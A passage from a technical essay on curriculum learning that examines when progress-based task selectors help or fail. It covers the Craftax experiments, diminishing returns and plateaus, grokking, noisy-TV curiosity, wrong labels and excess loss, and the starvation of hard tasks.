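Suppose the unit on addition also raises the solve rate on multiplication by 0.03. Its total is then 0.07, which is higher than the total for capital cities even with equal weights. The extra terms in this sum can also be negative, because training on one task can make the learner forget another. In a neural network, all tasks share the same parameters, so training on one usually affects others. Gradient alignment is a first-order estimate of the sum, with weights that depend on the choice of target set.

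After-effects are harder to deal with. Let V(m) be the progress the learner can expect from all the remaining decisions if it trains on m now and the selector then chooses as well as possible. The best task is the one with the largest

G(m | m) + V(m).

Practice in carrying digits might improve none of the measured tasks today and still make long additions learnable tomorrow. Its G is zero and its V is large. If none of the three conditions holds, the score becomes

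w(m) G(m | m) + Σ w(k) G(k | m) + V(m),

where V now counts weighted progress on all tasks. Computing V exactly would mean knowing how the learner will respond to every possible future curriculum. An engineer could search for a good curriculum by training the learner from scratch many times in different orders, but that would cost far more than the single run the curriculum was supposed to shorten.

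### The Craftax experiment

Pappalardo and colleagues tested how much the missing terms matter in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent explores randomly generated floors, gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. They wrote 256 goals, ranging from standing next to water to killing monsters on the lowest floor. The agent gets a reward of 1 when it reaches its assigned goal and nothing before that. The learner was a network of about 6 million parameters that started with no knowledge of the game. At each decision the selector drew 64 goals, and the learner practised each one in eight parallel copies of the game.

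The baseline selector followed absolute learning progress in the solve rate. It scored each goal by the square root of that progress times the goal's weight, drew 80 per cent of the goals in proportion to the score and drew the rest uniformly. The new method added estimates from a language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which judged before training began whether learning one goal would help with another. It judged every ordered pair of goals five times, and the share of positive answers gave the strength of the link. A goal's downstream value was the total strength of its best connections to goals that the learner had not yet solved, weighted by their importance. A connection could run through one intermediate goal, and each link multiplied its strength by a further 0.3. The score was then, apart from some rescaling,

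√|progress on m| × (weight of m + downstream value of m).

The method multiplied the two factors, so what a goal could unlock counted only while the learner's performance on that goal was changing. The method also used 10 per cent of its draws for goals that the learner rarely or never reached but was probably ready for, judging by its success on related goals. These replaced half of the uniform draws.

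In some runs, only one target goal counted, and the other 255 goals were available as practice. After about 1.5 billion steps in the game, the new method's average success rates over five runs were 44 per cent for reaching the first underground floor, 17 per cent for holding 64 pieces of wood and 79 per cent for placing a furnace, compared with 2, 0 and 0 per cent for the baseline. On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, both methods ended at a similar level, but the new one reached 50 per cent success earlier in every pair of runs. A selector that spent all its training on the target had no success on any of the four. The best run on the wood target shows how the practice helped. While success at 64 pieces was still zero, the selector concentrated on smaller amounts of wood, and it moved to the target as those became reliable.

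The baseline was handicapped in these runs because practice goals had a weight of zero. Progress on them earned nothing, so the selector drew goals almost uniformly until the learner made some progress on the target itself. Pappalardo and colleagues therefore repeated the test with half of the total weight spread over the practice goals. Rewarding progress on all goals alike did not make up for not knowing which ones lead to the target. The baseline learned to defeat skeletons sooner, though still later than the new method. It did worse at reaching the underground floor and still failed completely on wood and the furnace.

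The size of the advantage is uncertain. On the underground-floor target, the average was 44%, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points between runs. The researchers also chose the targets after pilot runs, keeping four that at least one method had reached and dropping two that none had, so the averages don't describe hard targets in general. To check the language model's judgements, they shuffled the goal labels on its network of links. The shuffled version kept some of the benefit, but in its successful runs on two of the targets, the shuffling had happened to give a high value to a real prerequisite, such as obtaining a wooden pickaxe, which the agent needs before it can build a furnace.

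With equal weights on all 256 goals, plain absolute learning progress did much better, beating both uniform sampling and a selector that favoured intermediate solve rates. The language model's estimates sped up the early stages a little, but the two methods ended with similar success rates, and about 94 per cent of the goals achieved by either were also achieved by the other. There were side effects, since one network learned all the goals, but ignoring them did little harm.

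Leaving out the estimates reduced performance more with a second type of learner, which could call its own behaviour for another goal as a subroutine lasting 32 steps. Its average success rate was 31.3 per cent with the estimates and 25.5 per cent without them, and it had at least some success on 41.3 per cent of the goals with them and 31.6 per cent without. The formulas predict this, because a skill that the learner can reuse directly has larger effects on other tasks. The shared settings had been tuned on the baseline, which if anything favoured it.

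### Diminishing returns and plateaus

Training on a task usually changes how much the next unit of training on the same task will help, so the last of the three conditions fails wherever a learning curve bends, even if training on one task has no effect on the others. Greedy choice can still be right if the curve bends toward diminishing returns.

Suppose successive units of training on task A bring gains of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and successive units on task C bring 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08. The tasks are equally important and don't affect each other. With three units of training available, a greedy selector, which always takes the largest available gain, takes 0.30 from A, 0.20 from C and 0.15 from A again, for a total of 0.65. Those are the three largest of the six gains, so no other schedule can do better. The same holds for any number of independent tasks with diminishing returns, because each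 task's larger gains come first and the selector never has to take a small gain to reach a larger one. The conditions in the previous analysis are therefore sufficient but not necessary.

That argument assumes that the selector knows the next gain. Under diminishing returns, knowing the past gains is almost as good, according to a result from the theory of bandits. *Tight Policy Regret Bounds for Improving and Decaying Bandits*, by Heidari, Kearns and Roth, studies a decision maker who repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs, between 0 and 1, change with use in ways not known in advance. The paper's motivating example is crowdsourcing, where workers improve with practice or get bored, but the options could equally be independent training tasks, with gains in performance as the payoffs. If payoffs can only fall, a greedy rule that picks the option with the highest last observed payoff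 earns a total that falls short of the best possible schedule's by no more than the number of options, however long the process runs. Intuitively, a drop in an option's payoff can mislead the decision maker only once, since the next try reveals it. So it is right to train on whatever has improved fastest if tasks are independent and equally important, returns diminish and the measurements are exact. Noise in the measurements creates a separate bias towards tasks with erratic scores.

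The next example replaces C with task B, whose gains over three successive units are 0, 0 and 0.90. We assume that neither A nor B yields further gains after three units, and that the selector moves on to B once A is exhausted.

| Units of training available | Best total | Units on A in the best schedule | Greedy total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 |
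| 4 | 1.20 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 1.40 | 3 | 1.40 |

With three units, the greedy selector trains only on A and ends at 0.50, when training only on B would have reached 0.90. Better measurement can't fix this, because the selector in the table already uses the exact next gains, and the next gain on B is zero. It would have to compare average gains over three units, which are 0.30 per unit for B and 0.17 for A. With six units the greedy selector catches up, because that is enough training for everything. Plateaus do the most damage when the training budget is large enough to cross some of them but too small to exhaust all the easier gains first.

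In the third column of the table, the best amount of training on A goes up as the budget grows, drops to zero, and then goes up again. Son and Sethi (2006), in *Metacognitive Control and Optimal Learning*, found similar behaviour when they worked out how a student should divide study time among items. If the learning curves have diminishing returns throughout, the student should spend more time on the items they know least well. If the curves are S-shaped, with slow progress at the start, the best division depends on the time available "in complex and surprising ways". So for S-shaped curves, no rule based only on the current state of each task can be right for every budget.

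Heidari and colleagues also analyse rewards that can only rise. The best schedule then uses a single option throughout. In their example, one option always gives a reward of 0.1 and another gives i/T on its i-th use, where T is the total number of tries. With T = 100, the improving option gives only 0.01 at first, so a greedy rule never picks it and collects 10 in total. Using the improving option every time would have given 50.5.

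Finding the best option takes time even for a good algorithm. The one from Heidari and colleagues tries every remaining option in turn and keeps two forecasts for each, a pessimistic one in which the payoff stops rising and an optimistic one in which it keeps rising at its latest rate. It drops an option once its optimistic forecast falls below another option's pessimistic forecast. This works if the payoffs rise by smaller and smaller amounts. Heidari and colleagues also prove that a long search is sometimes unavoidable. If all the options improve identically for a while and then one pulls ahead, any algorithm has to take about half of them past that point, on average, before it finds the right one. The same holds for a set of training tasks that all look flat when only one is about to improve quickly. Without other information, a selector has to train on tasks that stay flat in order to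 find the one that improves.

Whether real learning curves look more like A or like B depends partly on what the engineer measures. The loss over a whole domain of text tends to fall along a smooth curve with diminishing returns, the shape that Adaptive Data Optimization fits. The solve rate on a single hard task often starts out flat, because a learner that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. The choice of measure can matter even for the same learner over the same stretch of training. In the invented figures for the six questions, the loss fell by similar amounts, 0.22 on 214 × 36 and 0.29 on 37 + 48. But the probability of a right answer rose from 0.8 to 1.0 per cent on the multiplication and from 45 to 60 per cent on the addition, a gain more than 70 times as large. A selector that follows the loss would keep training on the multiplication, while one that follows the solve rate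 would treat it as a plateau.

### Does past progress predict future progress?

For tasks that have stopped improving, a selector needs an estimate of how likely another improvement is. Herrmann and Schmidhuber approach this problem through the theory of compression. They represent everything the learner has already encoded, together with the new data, as one long string of bits, and consider the shortest program that prints the string within a given time limit. If the limit is tight, the program may have to contain a copy of the whole string, but a looser limit may allow a shorter, slower program that rebuilds the string from an underlying pattern. As the limit grows, the length of the shortest program falls in steps, and each drop is a breakthrough in compression. The learner's history shows only the drops up to its present limit, so the selector has to estimate whether there are any more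 beyond it.

The answer depends on which strings the world is likely to produce. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three assumptions about this, called priors, using the example of a monkey at a keyboard. Under the Length Prior, the monkey types the string itself, so a string's probability depends only on its length. Under the Algorithmic Prior, the monkey types a program and the string is the program's output. A string that a short program can produce is then fairly likely, even if the program takes extremely long to run. The Speed Prior also starts from random programs but makes a string less likely the longer its program takes to run.

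For the first two priors, the chance of another breakthrough depends mainly on how long ago the last one was. They call this gap the stagnation length. If it is s, then

chance of a further drop ≈ 2^(−s),

up to a factor that grows at most polynomially with the length of the string. Each extra unit of stagnation halves the chance. Under the Speed Prior the chance is close to zero from the start, because a string that can be compressed further only by a very slow program is very unlikely in the first place. How many breakthroughs there have been hardly matters, and neither does their size, so long as they weren't tiny. This conflicts with common practice, as Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out, since most selectors rank tasks by the *size* of their recent progress.

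Suppose a selector compares each task's solve rate now with its solve rate 12 checks ago. One task rose by 0.40 ten checks ago and has been flat since. Another has just risen by 0.05 after a long period without change. The selector picks the first task because its rise was larger, but under the theory, the second is the better choice because it improved more recently. The theory's rule would be hard to apply as it stands, because it assumes exact breakthroughs, and in measured solve rates a small chance fluctuation also looks like very recent progress.

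The two priors give very different estimates of how much remains to be found. Suppose the shortest known program has 1,000 bits and the learner has explored up to 600 bits on the theory's effort scale. If there is another breakthrough, the program should shrink to about 998 bits under the Length Prior and about 800 under the Algorithmic Prior. After a long stagnation, another breakthrough is also about 400 times more likely under the Algorithmic Prior. Together, these two effects make expected progress about 40,000 times greater under the Algorithmic Prior, although it still halves with each unit of stagnation. So even if an engineer knows how quickly expected progress falls, the right time to give up on a task depends on a judgement about what kind of data it is.

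The result is hard to apply mainly because of its scale for effort. A level of t bits stands for a running time of BB(t), where BB is the Busy Beaver function, the longest time that any t-bit program can run before it stops. BB grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. In a well-known version that counts the states of a simple machine instead of bits, its first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. One more unit of stagnation can therefore mean vastly more computation. The theorem gives engineers no number to put into a selector, such as how many training steps it takes for the chance of a breakthrough to halve.

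Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore looked for the same pattern at realistic running times. They ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple computing systems, each program for at most 100,000 steps. This came to about 120 million programs in one system, 34 million in another and 2.3 billion in Brainfuck, a programming language with only eight instructions. For outputs that several programs produced, they could see how much shorter the description became with more running time. In all three systems, the average remaining progress shrank as the number of steps since the last improvement grew. The Speed Prior's estimates were less pessimistic than in the theory, since these running times were nowhere near Busy Beaver values.

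These experiments make the pattern more believable for ordinary computation, but they used tiny programs (at most 11 instructions in Brainfuck) and didn't train a neural network. To extend the result to machine learning, the researchers assume that a well-tuned learner stays close to the best compression possible for its effort. But gradient descent follows only one path and may miss a pattern it could have learned. The researchers also doubt that recency is all that matters in structured domains. Subjects such as biology and the weather have yielded discoveries at many levels of detail, and a long record of steady discovery in them is probably a better sign of further progress than one recent success.

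The same reasoning may explain why the size of past progress works better for large domains than this theory suggests. The loss on a whole domain averages over thousands of separate facts and skills. Each may be learned in a sudden step, but the average falls smoothly, so its recent slope is a reasonable forecast of its slope in the near future. If the loss follows the curve ε + βn^(−α) with α = 0.3, for example, the gain per sample falls by about 60 per cent each time the amount of data doubles, which is gradual enough for a recent measurement to remain useful. A single task, however, may improve in only one sudden step.

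### Late breakthroughs and stale estimates

Neural networks sometimes improve long after progress seems to have stopped. Researchers at OpenAI described an extreme form of this in 2022 and called it grokking. They trained small networks on part of the table for an arithmetic operation, such as division in a number system that wraps around after 97, and tested them on the rest. In their most dramatic example, the network had memorised almost all the training answers within 1,000 steps, but it showed little sign of having learned the rule it needed to answer the other questions until about 100,000 steps, and it got almost all of them right only after nearly a million.

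Neither of the obvious progress signals would have kept a selector on this task, which is task B on a much larger scale. Progress on the training questions stopped after the first 1,000 steps, while progress on the held-out questions stayed close to zero for about 100 times as long.

Grokking is consistent with the theory of Herrmann and Schmidhuber, in which strings exist for every possible staircase, including those with a large drop after a long flat stretch, though such strings are rare under the priors. But people don't pick training tasks at random. An engineer who includes a table of divisions knows that it follows a rule, and this knowledge should count for more than a flat curve. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept a version of this point when they say that if a system recognises a string as a mathematical proof, it may be right to expect progress to continue through many drops. A long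 stagnation is therefore stronger evidence against training on a page of unknown web text than against training on a problem that somebody has already solved.

Most selectors draw some of their tasks uniformly to guard against plateaus, but crossing a plateau this way is slow. If a selector draws a share u of its tasks uniformly and the rest by score, a task with a score of zero gets only u times the training it would get under uniform sampling. Without help from related tasks, it takes 1/u times as long to cross a plateau, which is five times as long with the 20 per cent share in the Craftax baseline and 20 times as long with the 5 per cent that Graves and colleagues reserved. A larger share shortens the delay but leaves less training for tasks that are improving now.

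Uniform draws also keep the progress estimates up to date, but a small share of them updates some estimates too rarely. In Pappalardo and colleagues' experiment, the program measured the solve rate only on goals the selector had just chosen and kept the old progress estimates for the rest. When all 256 goals counted equally, the baseline drew each goal with a score of zero about once every 20 decisions. Other training could have made the goal learnable in the meantime without changing its score. The program estimated progress from measurements in the last 12 decisions. If there were none, it treated the latest earlier measurement as if it were 12 decisions old, so a change that had built up over 20 decisions looked about two-thirds faster than it was.

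If a task's score is too high, the selector soon chooses the task, measures it again and corrects the score. A score that is too low can stay wrong for a long time because the selector rarely chooses that task. Testing the learner on every task at every decision would solve this problem, but it would take computation away from training.

The language model's estimates of readiness could also identify goals worth trying before the learner had solved them, because they relied on its success on related goals instead of its record on the goal itself. On the wood target, for example, success at collecting 32 pieces led the selector to try 64 while the solve rate for 64 was still zero. When these estimates were added to the baseline, the learner improved earlier on two of the four targets. When they were added to a selector that already used downstream value, the learner improved earlier on wood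 but later on the furnace. The early gains didn't consistently lead to higher final success.

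## Does measuring progress instead of error keep a learner away from noise?

A selector can make the mistake of dropping useful data during a plateau, or the opposite mistake of choosing data the learner can't learn from. Measuring progress instead of error prevents the simplest form of the second mistake, which is picking noise because the loss on it is high. This protection is weaker when the program measures changes in loss imprecisely or when the same noisy samples recur, and it disappears if the selector uses the solve rate as a stand-in for progress.

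### The noisy-TV problem

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the imagined television in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They had trained agents to seek prediction error in 54 simulated environments, mostly Atari games, and had seen no trouble with noise. So they put a TV in a maze of nine rooms and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent earned a reward for reaching the last room and a curiosity reward for prediction error. The TV slowed learning drastically, although in long runs some agents still learned to reach the last room every time.

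The agent keeps changing channels because the next one is irreducibly random, so every change earns a reward. Burda and colleagues point out that even without randomness, a model makes lasting errors if it is too small or receives too little information. Blad and colleagues observed this in a grid of connected rooms, where the agent saw only a small area in front of it and couldn't predict what a turn would reveal. With six rooms, an agent rewarded for prediction error spent most of its steps turning and did hardly better than one with no curiosity reward.

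The standard remedy is to reward a fall in error rather than error itself, because noise never becomes more predictable. Graves and colleagues tried this on text. They fitted 11 simple statistical models to the King James Bible and used each to generate a million characters. Each model predicted the next character from up to n earlier ones, with n ranging from 0 to 10. Text from the n = 0 model has the least structure and the highest irreducible loss, so a selector that followed prediction error would favour it. Selectors that followed the fall in loss tended to move towards the more structured text, but they did so slowly, and less decisively than most selectors that followed growth in the network's complexity.

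The reply worked less well for Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*. Their agent moved around a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half showed a fixed pattern of 200 binary pixels, and each cell in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured the model's average prediction error on the fixed patterns:

| What the agent sought | Final error on the fixed patterns |
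|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Fall in error on the pattern just seen | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Error above a learned noise level | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 |

Rewarding progress instead of error removed most of the damage, but the agent still learned less than one that moved at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to comparing the model before and after a single update, which gives an erratic estimate of progress. Measuring progress on the pattern just seen probably hurt too, because it overstates progress on noise. The best practical method used a second network to learn how much error would remain in each cell and rewarded only the error above that level, which is a form of excess loss. Random movement did well because the grid had no walls. The comparison covers only five runs in one small world.

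### Labels that change at every draw

Blad and colleagues tested selectors on image classification, where no agent has to travel. They divided ten image classes into groups of one, two, three and four. Every time the program drew an image, it gave the image a random label from the classes in its group. The best possible classifier is therefore wrong 0, 50, 67 and 75 per cent of the time in the four groups. They ran each selector with 20 random seeds and compared the areas under the learner's loss curve, scaled so that uniform sampling scores 1.00 and lower is better.

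| Signal | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | MNIST (handwritten digits) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Squared gradient length | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Absolute change in loss | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Gradient-momentum coupling | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The selector that followed prediction error gave far too much training to the noisiest group. Part of the loss is irreducible, so 1.23 understates the increase in the part that training could have removed.

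The change in loss was the difference between a group's average losses in the last two epochs (rounds of training), divided by the number of samples the group had received. With this signal, the learner reached the same final loss as under uniform sampling, but more slowly, and the selector's choices swung back and forth. Gradient-momentum coupling, the researchers' own signal, compares a sample's gradient with a running average of recent gradients. Random labels produce gradients in inconsistent directions, which cancel in the average. Neither signal clearly improved on uniform sampling, but unlike prediction error, they did no harm.

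### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, propose a steadier way to measure an agent's progress, called Learning Progress Monitoring. It uses two networks. A dynamics model predicts the agent's next observation from the current observation and action. An error model predicts how large the dynamics model's error would have been before its latest update. The method repeats three steps:

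1. The agent acts, and the program records the logarithm of the dynamics model's mean squared error on the new observation.
2. The agent's reward is the error model's prediction minus this logarithm.
3. At regular intervals, the program trains the dynamics model on stored observations and the error model on a short queue of recent errors.

Suppose an update cuts the mean squared error in a corridor from 0.08 to 0.04. The error model still predicts ln 0.08, so the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. For a TV showing static, the error model learns the average error and the dynamics model doesn't improve on it. Individual rewards vary, but they are positive about as often as negative, so they cancel over many visits.

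Hou and colleagues prove that the reward is at least a constant times the information gain, and zero when the model has learned nothing. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the proof guarantees only that learning earns a reward, not that a larger reward means more learning. The proof also averages over possible settings of the model's parameters, whereas the real error model averages over recent errors.

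The experiments are more persuasive. In a test with handwritten digits, one image always led to itself and another led to a random digit. With Learning Progress Monitoring, the reward for both fell to zero within about 150 steps. The method from *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), which subtracts an estimate of the noise from the error, took about 400 steps and for a while gave more reward for the random digits. In a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, agents using Learning Progress Monitoring visited an average of 1,434 when one wall showed static and 1,340 when standing idle brought up random photographs, the best results of the methods compared in both cases. With no noise in the maze, a method that rewards unfamiliar observations did slightly better, averaging 1,276 places against about 1,269 for Learning Progress Monitoring.

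Learning Progress Monitoring can explore less than other methods when there is no noise to avoid. In Mountain Car, a simple driving simulation, it explored 77 per cent of the possible states without noise, and four of the six other methods explored more. With noise it explored 67 per cent, the most of any method. The runner-up, which rewards disagreement among several models, fell from 91 to 61 per cent. The six-point lead is small compared with the standard deviation of 15 points between runs of Learning Progress Monitoring. In three Atari games, each played with and without noise, Learning Progress Monitoring had the highest score in four of the six comparisons, and noise lowered its scores by less than 5 per cent.

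### Chance differences count as progress

Learning Progress Monitoring keeps the sign of each change. Many selectors instead use absolute learning progress, so measurement error makes them keep favoring noise.

Suppose the program averages the loss over n random samples from a source, averages it over n new samples at the next check, and takes the absolute difference. The source is pure noise, so its true average loss never changes. If single losses have standard deviation σ, each average has variance σ²/n, and the difference between two averages has variance 2σ²/n. The average absolute value of a normally distributed quantity centred on zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the expected score is

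√(2/π) × σ√(2/n) = 2σ/√(πn).

With σ = 1 and n = 100, the noise's score is 0.11. A source that improves by 0.05 and has very steady losses scores about 0.05, so the selector prefers the noise. Halving the noise's score takes four times as many samples. Getting it below 0.05 takes 510 samples per check, and below 0.01 takes more than 12,700.

If the program keeps the sign of each change, the noise has an expected score of zero. The learner still appears to improve on it by more than 0.05 in about 36 per cent of comparisons, and the risk of such a false improvement grows with the number of noisy sources, but the rises and falls cancel over repeated checks. Engineers take absolute values anyway so that forgetting counts too, as in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), which describes training an agent in Minecraft.

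Another weakness of the signal that Blad and colleagues tested is that it favors groups with fewer samples. It divides the difference by the number of samples, n, so the score of a group whose loss isn't changing shrinks in proportion to n^(−3/2). Among such groups, one with a quarter as many samples as another would score eight times as high, so the selector tends to return to groups it has recently sampled less. This may have contributed to the swings in its choices.

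The size of chance differences between solve rates depends on the solve rate itself. If the learner attempts a question eight times at each check, a question it solves half the time shows an average absolute change of 0.20 by chance, while one it never solves shows no change. Choosing questions by absolute change in solve rate therefore partly favours those of intermediate difficulty. However, more accurate measurement doesn't always improve the learner. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) replaced a fixed 32 attempts per question with a procedure that stopped once the result was clear. Disagreement with a much more thorough measurement fell from 6.7 to 4.9 per cent, but accuracy on held-out problems changed by less than 0.8 points.

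When progress is measured by loss, it is better to test the old and new versions of the learner on the same held-out samples. If the learner's predictions for a noisy source haven't changed, the difference in loss is exactly zero on every sample. This requires a held-out set for each source and the computation to test on it.

### Noise that the learner can memorise

In the grid, the image groups and the agents' environments, the noise was new each time. A wrong label in a dataset stays the same, so a network can memorize it.

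Suppose the question is now about one past coin toss, and the answer in the dataset is always "heads". The learner's loss starts at 0.69. After enough repetitions, it gives "heads" a probability of 0.99, and the loss falls to 0.01. The program records progress of 0.68, but the learner still can't predict any other toss. If it gave "heads" the same probability on new tosses, its average loss on them would be 2.31, much worse than the 0.69 it started with.

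*Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) describes when this happens in image classifiers. Early in training, the correct labels dominate and move the network's predictions for mislabelled images towards their true classes. Later, the network may start to fit the wrong labels, and its accuracy on new images can drop. This timing can mislead a progress signal, because the loss on mislabelled images starts to fall when the loss on correctly labelled ones has little room left to fall.

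Measuring changes in the parameters doesn't solve this. Blad and colleagues acknowledge that their signal can't separate memorisation from useful learning, and they regard this as a property of learning progress itself. Held-out samples solve the problem when the selector scores a whole source, because memorising past coin tosses doesn't make new ones easier to predict. But a selector that scores single samples has no held-out version of each one. The risk is smallest when the learner sees each text only once, and larger in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, where it often sees the same questions many times.

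### The coin-flip question

A solve-rate selector can favour noise even with perfect measurements and no memorisation. Suppose a faulty program tosses a coin to mark each of the learner's answers to one question. The solve rate stays at one half, so the question's p(1 − p) is 0.25, the highest possible, while a good question that the learner solves 90 per cent of the time scores only 0.09. DAPO's filter also keeps the faulty question, because its marks are almost always mixed. Each update on that question reinforces whichever answers were marked correct by chance.

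According to *No Regrets* (2024), earlier researchers showed that choosing the highest p(1 − p) gives the greatest expected improvement in two simple learning settings. This result doesn't hold for the coin-flip question, because nothing the learner does can change its success rate. Predicting the variation in rewards directly, as *Goldilocks RL* does, wouldn't help, because the rewards for this question do vary. A signed measure of progress in the solve rate would average zero on this question. Real graders are rarely this bad, but *Rate or Fate?* (2026) identifies coding problems as a particular source of noisy rewards, because programs can be correct in many different ways and the sets of tests used to grade them are incomplete.

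A fixed but wrong answer key has a different effect, which *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026) works out for speech recognition. In group-relative training, if none of the learner's answers repeats the key's mistake, the mistake lowers all their rewards equally and so cancels out. If some answers repeat it, training reinforces them. A selector therefore ignores a question whose wrong key the learner never matches. But if the learner gives that wrong answer 30 per cent of the time, the question scores 0.21 and the selector picks it. The measured solve rate then rises as the learner gets worse, and even a signal based on rising success would count this as progress.

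Some engineers remove such questions before training. *Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral's reasoning model, describes a filter that samples 16 answers to each mathematics problem and drops the easiest problems and those the model never solves. It then drops problems where most of the answers agree with each other but not with the answer key. This removes problems with a wrong key if the model usually answers them correctly, but it may also discard a hard problem on which the model keeps making the same mistake.

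### Excess loss and wrong labels

Excess loss handles wrong labels differently because it compares the learner with a reference model that hasn't trained on them. For example, if the reference model in a ten-class problem gives an image's true class a probability of 0.95 and divides the rest equally among the other nine, its loss is 0.05 when the label is right and 5.19 when it is wrong. The learner in this example starts by guessing, then matches the reference model's 0.95 for the true class, and finally reaches 0.99.

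| Learner | Loss, right label | Excess loss, right label | Loss, wrong label | Excess loss, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 2.30 | 2.25 | 2.30 | −2.89 |
| As sure as the reference model | 0.05 | 0.00 | 5.19 | 0.00 |
| Surer than the reference model | 0.01 | −0.04 | 6.80 | 1.61 |

Early in training, excess loss strongly favours the correct label. Once the learner is more confident than the reference model, the wrong label scores higher. But if the learner starts to memorise the wrong label and its loss on that label falls below the reference model's loss of 5.19, the excess loss turns negative and the selector drops the sample. A progress signal would score the sample higher for the same fall in loss.

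In 2022, Mindermann and colleagues tested RHO-LOSS, their version of excess loss, on images with wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, high-loss selection, which takes the samples with the highest current loss, reached 90 per cent accuracy. When they changed 10 per cent of the labels at random, its accuracy fell to 28 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for uniform sampling and 91 per cent for RHO-LOSS. RHO-LOSS picked relatively few mislabelled images even with a small reference model, so the reversal in the table didn't dominate in practice. It also coped with ambiguous digits and with digits whose labels they had swapped between easily confused classes. On a million clothing photographs from the web, which have real labelling errors, high-loss selection reached 65 per cent, uniform sampling 70 and RHO-LOSS 72.

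The reference model must not learn the noise. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent of the labels wrong, Mindermann and colleagues updated the reference model on the samples the selector chose. The selector then picked more mislabelled images, especially later in training, and the learner's accuracy fell from 88.6 to 86.1 per cent. When both models memorise a wrong label together, the gap between them can stay large. A reference model trained on data with the same systematic mistakes would cause the same problem from the start, because it would predict the wrong labels and make them look learnable.

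### Noise in language-model data

Recent experiments on language models show where noise turns up and how much harm it does, but they don't directly test whether progress signals avoid it. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) is about choosing test examples rather than training data. On SST-2, a set of short texts labelled positive or negative, the method failed when a model with 70 billion parameters guided the choice. The model under test had a loss above 5 on 45 examples, meaning that it gave the recorded label a probability below 0.7 per cent, and three quarters of those labels were wrong. Two thirds of the labels were wrong among the 136 examples with a loss above 3, and removing all 136 fixed the failure. When a model with 7 billion parameters guided the choice, the method worked without any filtering. So with a strong model, a very high loss may be better evidence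 of a wrong label than of something left to learn.

*Token Cleaning* (2025) uses "noise" in a different sense, to mean uninformative tokens in fine-tuning data, such as common phrases that the model already learned in pretraining. A progress signal should give these tokens low scores because their loss has little room to fall, but this doesn't show how it would score wrong answers.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that accuracy fell consistently as the share of wrong answer keys rose, with measurable harm even at 20 to 30 per cent. When every key was wrong, accuracy dropped by 11.4 per cent on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, and by 8.6 per cent on the easier MATH-500. The model also wrote shorter solutions as the noise increased, and existing improvements to the training algorithm didn't prevent the damage.

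## When do progress signals favour easy samples?

A selector that skips samples on which the learner isn't improving will skip noise, but it will also skip hard samples on which the learner hasn't started to improve yet. The learner then trains less on those hard samples and has less chance to improve on them. "Easy" here means quick to learn, because samples the learner has already mastered show no progress either.

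Suppose the loss on a task is R above its floor and falls exponentially with training at rate k, so that progress per unit of training is kR. An easy task starts with R = 1 and k = 0.5, and a hard one with R = 3 and k = 0.05. Progress starts at 0.50 on the easy task and 0.15 on the hard one, although the learner has three times as much left to learn there. A selector that follows progress trains only on the easy task for about 2.4 units, until its R falls to 0.30, and then divides training between the two. If both floors are the same, a selector that follows raw loss trains only on the hard task for about the first 22 units.

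With these curves, the easy-first order does no harm because returns diminish on both tasks. A progress signal also does not always favour the easier task. In the bAbI experiment by Graves and colleagues, the selector that used the fall in loss on each batch concentrated on path finding, one of the harder tasks, until the network had solved it. The easy-first order becomes a problem when a hard task's curve is flat at the beginning.

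### Starvation of hard tasks

Many selectors measure how much a task's solve rate rose over a period without dividing by how much training the task received, so a task scores higher just for getting more training. Suppose a unit of training raises the solve rate twice as much on task E as on task H, and the selector allocates training in proportion to the latest rises. If both tasks start with equal shares, E's solve rate rises twice as much as H's in the first round, so E gets twice as much training in the second. E's solve rate then rises four times as much as H's, because E gets twice the training and gains twice as much from each unit. After five rounds, E gets 32 times as much training as H, whose share has dropped to 3 per cent, although E still gains only twice as much per unit of training.

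Dividing each rise by the number of samples stops this compounding. Taking the square root of progress, as Pappalardo and colleagues did in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, also stops it, and the ratio in this example then settles at 2 to 1.

The loop also weakens when E levels off, but H may need a lot of training before it shows any progress. In the simplest model of reinforcement learning, one parameter sets the log odds of success, and a small training step raises the solve rate p in proportion to [p(1 − p)]². A task with a solve rate of 20 per cent improves about 260 times as fast as one at 1 per cent. The harder task would improve just as fast if it reached 20 per cent.

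A task that the learner has never solved gives no progress signal. If the true solve rate is 0.1 per cent, eight attempts include a success less than 1 per cent of the time, and until one succeeds, the measured progress is zero, the same as for an impossible task. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues trained an agent to collect 107 kinds of item in Minecraft, and later realised that their list also contained six that it couldn't obtain. Before the agent found its first diamond, its record gave no reason to rank diamonds above those six.

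The starting solve rate can add to the bias. In Craftax, the program used by Pappalardo and colleagues set every goal's solve rate to zero before the first measurement. A goal that an untrained learner already reached half the time by luck would therefore look like one it had just learned.

### Processing time and small reference models

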